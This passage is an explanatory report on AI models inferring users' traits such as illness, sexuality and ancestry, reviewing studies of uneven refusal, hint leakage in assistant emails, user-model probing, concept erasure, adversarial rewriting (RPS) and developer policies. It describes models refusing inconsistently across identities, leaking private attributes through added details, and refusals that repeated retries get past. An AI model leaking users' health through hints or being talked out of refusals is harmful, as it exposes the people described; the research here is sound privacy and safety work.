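Datta and colleagues also found that refusals depend on the identity a user names. They gave the two image models 1,002 AI-generated faces and asked them to make each person look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, and gay or straight. OpenAI's model still refused between 17 and 30 percent of requests after five tries, depending on the set of faces, while Gemini refused almost none. OpenAI's model refused requests with the word "gay" more often than those with "straight", and requests naming Asian or Hispanic people more often than those naming Black or white people.

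In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) found similarly uneven refusal in text. They put the names of 41 groups into 800 requests for harmful writing. On average, the three models they tested refused more often when the target was Mexicans, Jews or transgender people than when it was Americans, Taoists or men. These requests were for abuse, however, rather than inference.

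OpenAI's image model sometimes refused a request and then complied with an identical one. If a model refuses a request 80 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, it will refuse five attempts in a row only about 33 percent of the time ($0.8^5$). Such a model offers much less protection against someone who keeps asking than against someone who asks once.

### Not acting on it

The image models that refused to identify who was gay usually followed requests to make a face look gay. Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones, and the classifiers were right 83 to 88 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Following the requests was bound to produce some difference, and none of the pictures revealed anything about a real person. But the result shows that a model can refuse to use a stereotype in one task and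 rely on it in another.

Hirota and colleagues provide better evidence, because they never asked the models to use a person's identity. They attached a photograph, described it as the user's own, and gave the model an unrelated task, such as writing a story about an imaginary person. None of the models refused, and the photograph influenced the answers of all 20. For example, mechanics appeared more often in stories for men and nurses in stories for women. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means that the user's sex made no difference to the stories, GPT-5 scored 14.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.6 and the worst model 48.

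#### Hints in an assistant's emails

A health trait can influence a model's output in the same way. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants that remember things about their users and write to other people for them. They invented ten users and gave each one 27 ordinary memories about work, hobbies and daily life, plus three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute. Six of the ten attributes were health-related: type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome and gout. The others were Judaism, Islam, financial distress and low income.

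The assistant drafted a reply to a routine message, such as a travel coordinator's question about a hotel booking. Another model then read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes. There were ten such tasks, which made 950 cases after the researchers dropped implausible combinations such as a pregnant man.

Huang and colleagues left out cases in which the assistant needed the sensitive information to do the task. To correct for lucky guesses, they repeated each case without the three sensitive records and subtracted the rate of correct guesses. The remaining rate includes both outright statements of an attribute and inferential leakage, meaning clues that let a reader work out an attribute the reply never states.

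The researchers tested five models with two sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions asked for a personalized reply. The privacy instructions added that the assistant should not overshare sensitive information and include only the details the recipient needed. The researchers collected five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the attribute.

| Model | Ordinary: stated | Ordinary: reader could infer | Privacy: stated | Privacy: reader could infer |
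|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy instructions, three of the models stated the attribute in less than 1 percent of cases, but a reader could infer it in 16 to 25 percent. Many of the clues came from requests the assistant added to be helpful, such as a small fridge for medication, a low-salt meal, or a seat near the restroom.

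With the instructions, the same three models met all the needs that mattered to the task in 90 to 95 percent of cases, only about one percentage point less than without them. Telling a model to be discreet is therefore worthwhile, even though it doesn't solve the problem.

Longer reasoning mainly reduced how often the model stated the attribute outright. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 18.1 percent of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.9 percent at its highest. The reader's first guess was right in 42.2 percent of cases at the lowest setting and 35.4 percent at the highest. With the privacy instructions, more reasoning brought no steady improvement.

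Deleting the names of the attributes from the assistant's memory reduced leakage only under the ordinary instructions. For example, a tax record no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes but still listed insulin and glucose monitors. Across all the attributes, GPT-6.1-Sol's leakage under the ordinary instructions fell from 40.8 to 33.9 percent, and the share of cases in which it stated the attribute fell from 10.3 to 2.2 percent. Under the privacy instructions, leakage was 25.2 percent with the original records and 25.3 percent without the names.

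These figures make the leaks look somewhat subtler than they are. Huang and colleagues counted an attribute as stated only if the reply used a word from a short list, so an email saying that the user would carry insulin on the plane counted as a hint. The rates also combine five replies, while a real user would send only one. But over months of emails to the same colleague, the hints could add up.

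### Not forming it

A model that never estimated whether the woman has diabetes could not state or act on such an estimate. To enforce a rule against making these estimates, a developer would need to find out what a model has inferred but not said. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for a language model's inferences about the person it is talking to. In one experiment, a user says they like lifting heavy weights, and the model must fill in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style profile. The paper then looks for the neurons that led to the answer.

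Researchers often look for a user model with a probe, a simple classifier used to predict a trait from the numbers inside a model. In 2024 a team led by Yida Chen used probes to build a dashboard. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the dashboard showed people the chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and social class, and let them change those estimates. Participants said it gave them a greater sense of control, and it helped them expose biased behavior.

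The probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time, but they may have detected clues in the text rather than a conclusion the model had drawn. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the words and letter patterns in the conversations did almost as well. For age, for example, both were right 98 percent of the time.

Changing the numbers inside a model is a better test. If a trait's representation affects what the model does, changing it should change the model's answers. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with three open models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about users in real conversations, covering 13 traits such as gender, income and education. They then compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers that were enough to reproduce its answers.

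Editing those numbers made one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, switch to the chosen answer 78 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random changes of the same size. In the study's illustration, lowering a user's inferred income leads the model to recommend cheaper travel. The edits weren't precise, since they also changed the model's answers about other traits 37 percent of the time. Still, the results show that these models have internal estimates about their users that influence what the models write. None of the 13 traits was an illness, and the models are small, so the study doesn't show how a leading model represents a user's health.

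A ban on forming inferences would be hard to obey. A model that reads a post about a broken insulin pump, for example, can't avoid connecting it with diabetes. Such a ban could also make models less safe. Holmov and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on what it infers about the user's intentions. Models can't consider who is asking, and why, without making inferences about people.

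Holmov and colleagues warn that if a model is trained not to state an inference, the inference may still influence the model and be harder to inspect. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of the demographic traits that models infer from users' questions, describes a risk from inferences that models do state, which other systems could store and act on, creating profiles that users can't see, correct or opt out of. A dashboard like Chen's could let a woman find out that a model has inferred she has diabetes and object, though it would not stop the model from making the inference.

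### Making a model unable to form it

The most secure protection would be a model that cannot infer a trait, rather than one that refuses to. Researchers have tried to build such models through concept erasure, which aims to remove information about the trait from the numbers a model uses to represent a text while keeping other information. The simplest methods remove only linear traces, meaning those that a weighted sum of the numbers would reveal, so more flexible classifiers can often still recover the trait.

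Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, developed a method that gradually removes a trait from a model's representation, and they measured how much useful information is lost as it does so. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that strong erasure often discards a large part of the representation.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this cost. They train one network to produce a cleaned version of a text's numbers and a second to rebuild the original from the cleaned version. The second network also receives the erased trait, such as gender, so the cleaned version has no need to contain it. Training minimizes

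$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ind}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ measures the error in the rebuilt version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ind}}$ measures how strongly the cleaned version still depends on gender, and $\lambda$ sets the priority of erasing over preserving.

They tested this on biographies, trying to hide each person's gender while preserving their profession. When they cleaned text representations from the language model BERT, a classifier could identify gender only about 56 percent of the time, roughly the same as guessing. Another classifier picked the right profession out of 28 about 74 percent of the time. With Akbari and colleagues' method, at the same level of erasure, that figure was 56 to 61 percent. With a newer Llama model, Simai and colleagues got 81 percent of professions right, but a classifier could still identify gender 63 percent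 of the time.

These methods work best when the trait has little to do with the useful information. Simai and colleagues' mathematical guarantee assumes that the two are independent, and they acknowledge that when the two overlap, nobody can fully erase the trait without losing some of the useful information.

In health, the trait to be hidden and the need to be predicted overlap a great deal. Suppose a gym uses step data to find which of its 1,000 members need a gentle training plan. A hundred members have diabetes, and 60 of them need the plan, compared with 180 of the other 900. If the gym erases every trace of diabetes from the data, its software has to pick the same share of each group. It makes the fewest mistakes by picking 20 percent of each, which at best covers all 180 people without diabetes who need the plan, but only 20 of the 60 people with diabetes who need it.

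The tests also gave the classifiers only the cleaned numbers, while a chatbot has the whole conversation and general medical knowledge. Removing its ability to connect thirst, weight loss and tiredness with diabetes would make it useless to a patient who described those symptoms. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that developers can't weaken models' general reasoning without making them less useful, so much of the work of protecting privacy falls to the people who write the posts.

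### Rewriting posts before a model reads them

People can protect themselves by removing clues before they post, but most do it badly. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, only 28 percent of participants' rewrites hid the attribute they were told about. Software can do better by testing each draft against a model that tries to infer the trait.

TRACE, a rewriting method from Yan and colleagues, finds the words a language model weighs most heavily when it infers an attribute, and prompts a model to explain its inference step by step. A second model then rewrites the revealing passages, and the process repeats. On one set of invented posts, GPT-4o correctly inferred 71 percent of attributes from the originals and about 27 percent from the rewritten versions. On a second set, its accuracy fell from 71 to 34 percent.

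Some attributes are much easier to hide than others. In tests with an older open model, Llama2-13B, rewriting cut accuracy for location from 74 to 7 percent and for occupation from 51 to 17 percent. Accuracy fell less for gender, from 79 to 53 percent, and for income, from 51 to 41 percent. A model that has only two or three answers to choose from will often be right even when few clues remain.

Yan and colleagues also developed a method called RPS, which adds a short piece of text to an otherwise unchanged post to make a model decline to infer anything from it. Combining RPS with rewriting cut the accuracy of four open models from around 50 percent to below 5 percent. But finding text that works requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which closed models such as GPT-4o didn't provide. The added text often worked on related models too, but it can't stop a human reader from noticing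 the same clues.

For models that answer anyway, the researchers can add text chosen to produce a wrong answer. With Qwen2.5, this cut accuracy from 58 to 10 percent. This defense is risky for health traits, because an employer who wrongly believes a woman is ill can treat her as badly as if she were.

Rewriting can also remove what the writer wanted to say. A man who asks an online forum about insulin doses has to mention his diabetes to get useful answers, but he doesn't have to mention his town or job. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first identifies what a post is for, then removes only the clues it doesn't need. On Reddit-style posts, the method reduced the share of correct inferences from 65 to 35 percent. An earlier rewriting method reduced it to 37 percent, but its rewrites scored 0.79 out of 1 for usefulness,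 compared with 0.92 for the new method. Income was again hard to hide, and the model inferred it just as often after the rewrite.

None of these studies tested whether rewriting hides an illness. Rewriting doesn't help with posts that somebody has already copied, or with a week of step counts, which the woman can't change without making them false. It protects only people who know about the danger and make the effort.

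### What refusal achieves when other tools exist

If a leading model refuses a request, the user can try an open model, which anyone can download and run. Many open models also refuse by default. In Hirota and colleagues' tests, three recent open models declined to answer between 35 and 94 percent of the questions about people in pictures. But determined users can get past many refusals, especially in a model they run themselves.

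Small open models are also worse at inferring attributes from indirect clues. On Yan and colleagues' first set of posts, before any rewriting, four such models inferred 50 to 57 percent of attributes correctly, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o. Open models have improved since, and these attributes didn't include illnesses, so the figures are only a rough guide.

When a leading model refuses, most of the protection comes from people who don't bother to look elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people each ask the model about an acquaintance, and it gives 710 correct answers. If it refused, and 800 of them gave up while the other 200 turned to an open model that is right 55 percent of the time, they would get 110 correct answers, a fall of about 85 percent. If all 1,000 turned to the open model, they would get 550 correct answers, a fall of only about 23 percent. Nobody has measured how many people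 would give up.

Refusal should work best against requests that only a general model can answer. When someone pastes in a colleague's messages and asks what is wrong with her, a small predictive model can't help, because nobody has thousands of similar messages matched to diagnoses to train it on. Answering requires general knowledge, such as that "my numbers were high again" could refer to blood sugar and that a canceled lunch might mean nothing. Someone who is only curious about a colleague is also unlikely to install and run another model after a refusal.

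An insurer, by contrast, has years of claims and could collect step counts from the same customers. Logistic regression did nearly as well as StepFM at inferring illness from step counts, so an insurer would hardly be affected if every chatbot refused. It would probably prefer logistic regression anyway, because the method gives the same customer the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. Developers can't sensibly make models refuse to help with logistic regression, since medical researchers use it every day.

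Photographs and voice recordings fall between these cases. A specialized model can infer some traits from them, but building one requires thousands of labeled examples, which hospitals and large insurers could collect but a landlord or a jealous partner could not. If a company published such a predictor as a free app, though, the landlord would no longer need a chatbot, and refusals by leading models would offer much less protection.

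### Where to enforce a rule

A rule against inferring a trait can take effect in the model, in a product built on it, in the developer's contract with a business customer, or when someone makes a decision that the inference would influence.

| Where the rule applies | What it can take into account | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The conversation | Everyone who uses that model | Can't check who is asking or why, and refusals vary |
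| The product | The product's purpose, users and stored data | Users of that product | Other products may have no such rule |
| The customer contract | Patterns across a customer's requests | Businesses that sign it | Depends on the developer noticing and acting |
| The regulated decision | The decision, its records and its results | Every regulated insurer or employer, whatever tool they use | Doesn't cover gossip or private choices |

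A rule in the model reaches the most people, but the model has to apply it with the least information, because it can't distinguish the woman asking about her own step counts from an employer who says they are his. The rule is therefore most useful when the request itself reveals the problem, such as when someone names an acquaintance and asks whether he has HIV.

Product makers can avoid some of these difficulties because they know what their product is for and can often check who is using it. For email assistants, Huang and colleagues suggest giving the model only the memories that a task requires. A model that never sees the record about insulin can't hint at it when booking a hotel. They also suggest having a second model remove revealing details before the email is sent, and asking the user to approve a reply that might still contain some.

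The filter would have to judge whole records, since removing only the attribute names in the test left most of the leakage in place. It could also remove useful information, such as the woman's need for a fridge to store her insulin. The assistant can ask whether the room has a fridge without explaining why.

Contracts suit businesses that send many requests. A developer can learn little about the sender's purpose from one week of step counts, but 10,000 such records labeled with applicants' names look like underwriting. The developer can forbid that use in its terms and close the account of a company that ignores them. But it then loses a customer, and the company can switch to an open model. The applicants haven't signed the contract, so they usually can't enforce it.

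A rule about an insurer's decision applies whether the insurer used a leading chatbot, an open model or a spreadsheet, and a regulator can enforce it without knowing what any model produced. So it is the only effective rule where a simple regression is nearly as accurate as the best model. But no regulator supervises what a woman's brother, landlord or colleagues suspect or say about her in private, and they are the people most likely to need a chatbot's help.

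## Which requests a model should decline

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make two of the most widely used chatbots, both publish rules that affect attribute inference. Anthropic's rules mainly restrict what people may do with its models, while OpenAI's mainly describe how its models should behave. Both leave hard cases unresolved, especially when one private person asks about another.

### What developers' rules cover

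Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its models, from people chatting with Claude to companies that build products on it. Like the EU AI Act, it forbids systems that use biometric data to sort people by a list of traits. Both lists cover race, beliefs, sexual orientation and a few other traits, but neither includes health. A landlord who had Claude guess tenants' religion from their photographs would break this rule. If he had it look for signs of illness instead, he might break a separate rule against misusing health data or collecting it without permission. It is unclear under the policy whether a guess about an illness counts as health data.

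Another rule forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on biometric categorization has no medical exception of its own. Neither rule prohibits analysis that is consensual, aggregated or anonymized, unless it serves a forbidden purpose.

Insurance underwriting is allowed but counts as a high-risk use, along with promotion decisions and medical diagnosis. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before the insurer acts on it. The insurer must also tell the applicant that it used AI, but it doesn't have to tell her what the model inferred about her.

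OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on October 29, 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the changes, the Spec tells a model to distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and to answer fully and accurately when a user asks how it used information about her. If a model left sugary snacks out of the woman's training plan because it had inferred that she might have diabetes, she could ask why and should get the real reason.

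The new version also calls for contextual integrity. In its example, a woman tells the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, which must not reveal the pregnancy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach models what to do in difficult cases. The complaint fits this example, since the woman disclosed her pregnancy and the model only has to keep it private. In a harder example, a colleague would paste in her messages and ask whether she is pregnant.

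Mowshowitz also reports that the Spec's highest-level rules, which users and developers can't override, now put more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. Reading out a stored diagnosis clearly exposes private information, but it is less clear whether guessing one does. The Spec also describes a goal, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

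Developers test some of these behaviors before releasing a model and publish the results in system cards. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o covered inferences from voices. OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions that a recording can't answer, such as how intelligent a speaker is, and to answer cautiously when there is evidence, such as an accent that suggests a nationality. The share of correct responses rose from 60 percent in an early version to 84 percent in the released one.

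A rule against groundless guesses does not fully protect information about illness. Speech models can detect depression better than chance, so a recording contains evidence of it, but the speaker may still want to keep it private. The rule also permits more inferences as models improve.

### Eight requests

The table shows how a model would handle eight requests under each position. The last column gives the fact that matters most in deciding whether to help.

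| Request | Refuse by category | Allow accurate inference | Restrict use | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman asks about her own step counts | Refuse, unless the rule exempts users' own data | Give an estimate | Give an estimate and suggest a blood test | Whose data they are |
| A husband asks whether his wife is depressed | Refuse | Answer if such guesses prove accurate | Help him support her without diagnosing her | What he will do with the answer |
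| A life insurer scores applicants from their purchases | Refuse | Score them where the law allows | Refuse without a regulator's approval | Whether insurers may price on purchases |
| An employer looks for likely pregnancies | Refuse | Refuse, because he can't lawfully act on the estimate | Refuse | His power over the women's jobs |
| An auditor estimates customers' ancestry | Refuse | Give estimates | Report group totals only | Whether anyone learns an individual's label |
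| A clinician's scan model reports race | Leave race out | Report it | Leave it out unless care requires it | Whether it would change the patient's care |
| A genealogist studies the dead | Refuse, unless the rule exempts the dead | Answer | Answer, but protect living relatives | Whether the answer reveals anything about the living |
| A platform estimates users' ages | Allow, if age is not on the list | Estimate them | Estimate them only to protect minors | What happens to users it labels as minors |

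### A user's own data and a spouse's mood

The woman with the fitness tracker has the strongest claim to an answer, because the step counts are hers and she asked. A model following a strict ban on health inferences would still refuse her, which is a good reason to exempt people's questions about themselves.

When a woman asks whether her walking data suggests diabetes, the model can't tell whether she is really the one asking or an employer has pasted in her data and called it his own. But it can give an answer that helps her more than him. It could explain that people who walk this little have diabetes more often than average, that its estimate is too rough to rely on, and that a blood test would show whether she has it. An employer can't take the test for her, so he would have only a vague statement about someone who probably isn't diabetic. Before giving an estimate, the model should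 also warn her that she may have to mention it when she applies for insurance.

A company that builds a fitness app on Claude would need a qualified person to review any message telling a customer that she probably has diabetes, because Anthropic counts diagnosing a condition as high-risk. General education about exercise or illness needs no review. A small company might therefore send every customer the same advice about walking more, and never mention that one customer's pattern is worrying. The rule prevents careless diagnoses, but some customers could miss an early warning because of it.

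A husband who pastes his wife's messages into a chatbot may want to help her, or he may want evidence for a custody dispute. Even people who favor accurate inference have little reason to let the model diagnose her, because nobody has measured how often such guesses are right.

The husband doesn't need a diagnosis to help his wife. The model can describe the signs of depression, suggest how to ask her about her mood and explain what a doctor could do. This advice is useful whether she is depressed, grieving or exhausted, and it makes no claim about her health that he could quote in court.

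If the messages suggest that she might kill herself, the model should go further and tell him that she may be in danger and how to get urgent help, even though this means drawing a conclusion about her. The risk that she could die if the model says nothing outweighs the awkward conversation that a false alarm would probably cause.

### Insurers and employers

The three positions differ most on whether a model should help the life insurer score 10,000 applicants by the illnesses their purchases suggest. Laws on genetic testing mostly wouldn't prevent this, so people who favor accurate and lawful inference would let the model help. Those who would restrict how inferences are used would first want a regulator to approve pricing based on purchases.

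Anthropic's safeguards would do little for the applicants. Reviewing all 10,000 scores at five minutes each would take one underwriter about 21 working weeks, so the insurer would be tempted to make the reviews superficial. An applicant who learns only that the insurer used AI won't know that buying glucose tablets raised her premium, so she can't explain that they were for her father.

The insurer might also avoid the review by having a model help write a regression, then using the regression to score applicants. The policy doesn't require a review when software applies a fixed formula and the model exercises no judgment about the individual.

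OpenAI's rules are broader but vaguer. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and Mowshowitz found this part unchanged in the new version. The phrase arguably covers turning away thousands of people because of predicted illnesses, but also ordinary underwriting, which excludes people on a large scale too.

A model should decline to score the applicants unless the insurer has approval, because nobody has shown that its guesses are good enough to affect what people pay. Refusing will keep a chatbot's untested judgment out of the insurer's prices, although the insurer can still build its own predictor and use purchases to set prices.

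By contrast, all three positions imply that a model should refuse when an employer asks which of his staff are likely to be pregnant. US law has treated pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination since 1978, so he can't lawfully use the estimate to decide whom to promote.

He might say that he only wants to plan for parental leave, but he doesn't need names for that. Suppose his staff have taken an average of six leaves a year. If the leaves are independent of one another, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events:

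$$P(X\le 9)=\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{6^k e^{-6}}{k!}\approx 0.92$$

If he budgets for nine leaves, he will have enough money in about 92 percent of years. The model can calculate this without estimating anything about a particular employee. But it should refuse if he asks which employees are likely to be away for several months next year, because the answer could identify the same women without mentioning pregnancy.

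### Auditors and clinicians

An auditor checking an insurer for discrimination needs estimates of customers' race or ancestry only to compare groups, so the model can report each group's rejection rate without revealing how it labeled individual customers. This also makes it harder to misuse the model by posing as an auditor, because a company that wants to avoid Black customers needs to know who they are, and a table of rejection rates doesn't identify them.

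Totals can still reveal an individual's label if users can request unlimited totals. A user could request the number of Black customers in a group of 50, then request it again with one customer removed, and subtract to find that customer's label. A product for auditors should therefore set a minimum group size and block requests for groups that differ by only a few people.

Anthropic's ban on biometric categorization doesn't cover estimates from surnames and addresses, which aren't biometric data. The policy is less clear on whether an auditor may use photographs. The finished report would be aggregated analysis, which the policy allows, but the model would have to categorize each face to produce it.

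One solution would be to verify auditors. Anthropic already lets some cybersecurity and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI limits one of its life-science models to organizations and users it has approved. A verified auditor could use photographs under conditions that an anonymous user couldn't be trusted to follow.

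The clinician's scan model can predict self-reported race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't justify including race in its report. The patient knows how she identifies, and the clinician can ask her. An inferred label adds little medical information and could affect her care without her knowledge.

A 2009 American formula for kidney function shows how this could do harm. It multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients, so a score of 18 became 20.9 and the patient's kidneys looked healthier. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their score is 20 or lower, so the adjustment could delay that start for a Black patient. In 2021, kidney specialists recommended a formula that doesn't use race. If a scan model had automatically supplied race to the old formula, the doctor and patient might not have noticed.

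The model should therefore leave race out of its reports by default. That doesn't stop race from influencing its diagnoses, so the hospital should also compare the model's error rates between groups, using patients' self-reported race.

### Studying the dead

A genealogist might ask what killed a man whose 1890 death certificate lists "chorea" (uncontrollable jerking movements). The model could reply that Huntington's disease and rheumatic fever are both possible causes. The man can't lose a job or an insurance policy, and European data protection law doesn't cover the dead. Many people also take up genealogy to learn where their ancestors came from, and refusing to help them would protect almost nobody.

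But an answer about a dead person can also reveal a living relative's risk. If the man carried the Huntington's mutation, each of his children had a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. Without other information about the family, the chance is 25 percent for a grandchild and 12.5 percent for a great-grandchild. A genealogist who is his great-granddaughter may have wanted to fill a gap in the family tree, not to learn about her own risk.

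The model could ask whether he is a relative before it discusses inheritance. It should also decline to list the suspected disease under living people's names in an online family tree, where an employer or life insurer might find it. With these precautions, even someone who wants models to refuse whole categories of inference has little reason to forbid research on the dead.

### Estimating users' ages

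Developers also make some inferences. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should, for example, refuse sexualized or violent roleplay with them and encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult when there are signs of danger.

These principles only work if ChatGPT can tell who is under 18, and teenagers can lie about their age. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor, using signals such as how long the account has existed and when the user is active. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

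Mistakes are inevitable at this scale. A system with 1,000 minors among its 10,000 users might correctly flag 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flag 5 percent of the adults. It would then flag 900 minors and 450 adults, so a third of the flagged users would be adults, and 100 minors would still get the adult version.

That error rate would be unacceptable for an insurer that turned people away, but it is easier to defend here because a misclassified adult loses only some features and can get them back. Proving her age may reduce her privacy, however, since a photograph of her face is more sensitive than the hours at which she uses a chatbot. The company should therefore offer other forms of proof, and it should delete the evidence afterward.

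A list of forbidden health and ancestry traits would probably omit age, but age predicts almost every disease. An age estimate made to protect teenagers could therefore help an insurer or advertiser guess adults' health. A restriction on use would let the company choose safeguards with the estimate but not sell it or target advertisements with it.

### When the model can't check the purpose

People who hold the three positions could agree on several of these requests if the rules against whole categories of inference made exceptions for users' own data, data about the dead, and group totals. They would still disagree about requests whose purpose is unknown, where the model has to weigh honest users against dishonest ones.

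Let $q$ be the share of people sending a certain request who would use the answer to harm someone, and let $H$ be the average harm each of them would do. Let $B$ be the average benefit to everyone else of getting the estimate instead of the best alternative reply. Refusing does more good than answering when

$$qH>(1-q)B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

Suppose telling a malicious user whether a named acquaintance has HIV does 20 times as much harm as telling an honest user does good. The model should then refuse if more than one in 21 askers, or about 5 percent, is malicious. If the harm and benefit are equal, as they might be for step counts that users say are their own, it should refuse only if more than half of the users are lying and mean harm.

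Nobody has measured $q$ for these requests, and the three positions would put different values on the other terms. People who believe an inference can itself violate someone's privacy would count a harm even when the asker means well, so they would refuse more often. Those who favor accurate inference would set $B$ higher, because they think honest users lose a great deal when a model withholds the truth. People who want to restrict use would try to lower $q$ by checking users' identities. Better evidence about users' behavior would narrow these disagreements, but it can't settle whether a well-meant guess about another person's illness wrongs her.

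### What to offer instead of an estimate

An honest user loses less from a refusal when the model offers a better alternative reply. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2025, when it changed the Model Spec's preferred style of refusal to "safe completion", which it expected to make responses more helpful and more open about where the limits are.

A good alternative to inferring a trait gives the user what they legitimately need without the estimate. If an employer is worried about his staff's health, the model could help him write to everyone about voluntary health checks, with results that go only to the employees. He doesn't need to know which of them has diabetes. If a man is worried about a friend's HIV status, the model can explain how testing and treatment work, and what to do if he thinks he has been exposed.

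The model should also be honest about why it is declining. If it tells the employer that step counts contain no information about diabetes, it is lying to him, and he may conclude that sharing them is harmless. It should say that it doesn't estimate other people's illnesses for employers. It should give the same reply whatever the step counts suggest, so that the refusal reveals nothing.

Some users have a good purpose but phrase their request badly. An auditor might ask for the race of every customer in a spreadsheet when the audit needs only group totals. The model should decline to label individual customers but should offer the totals, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which wording will work.
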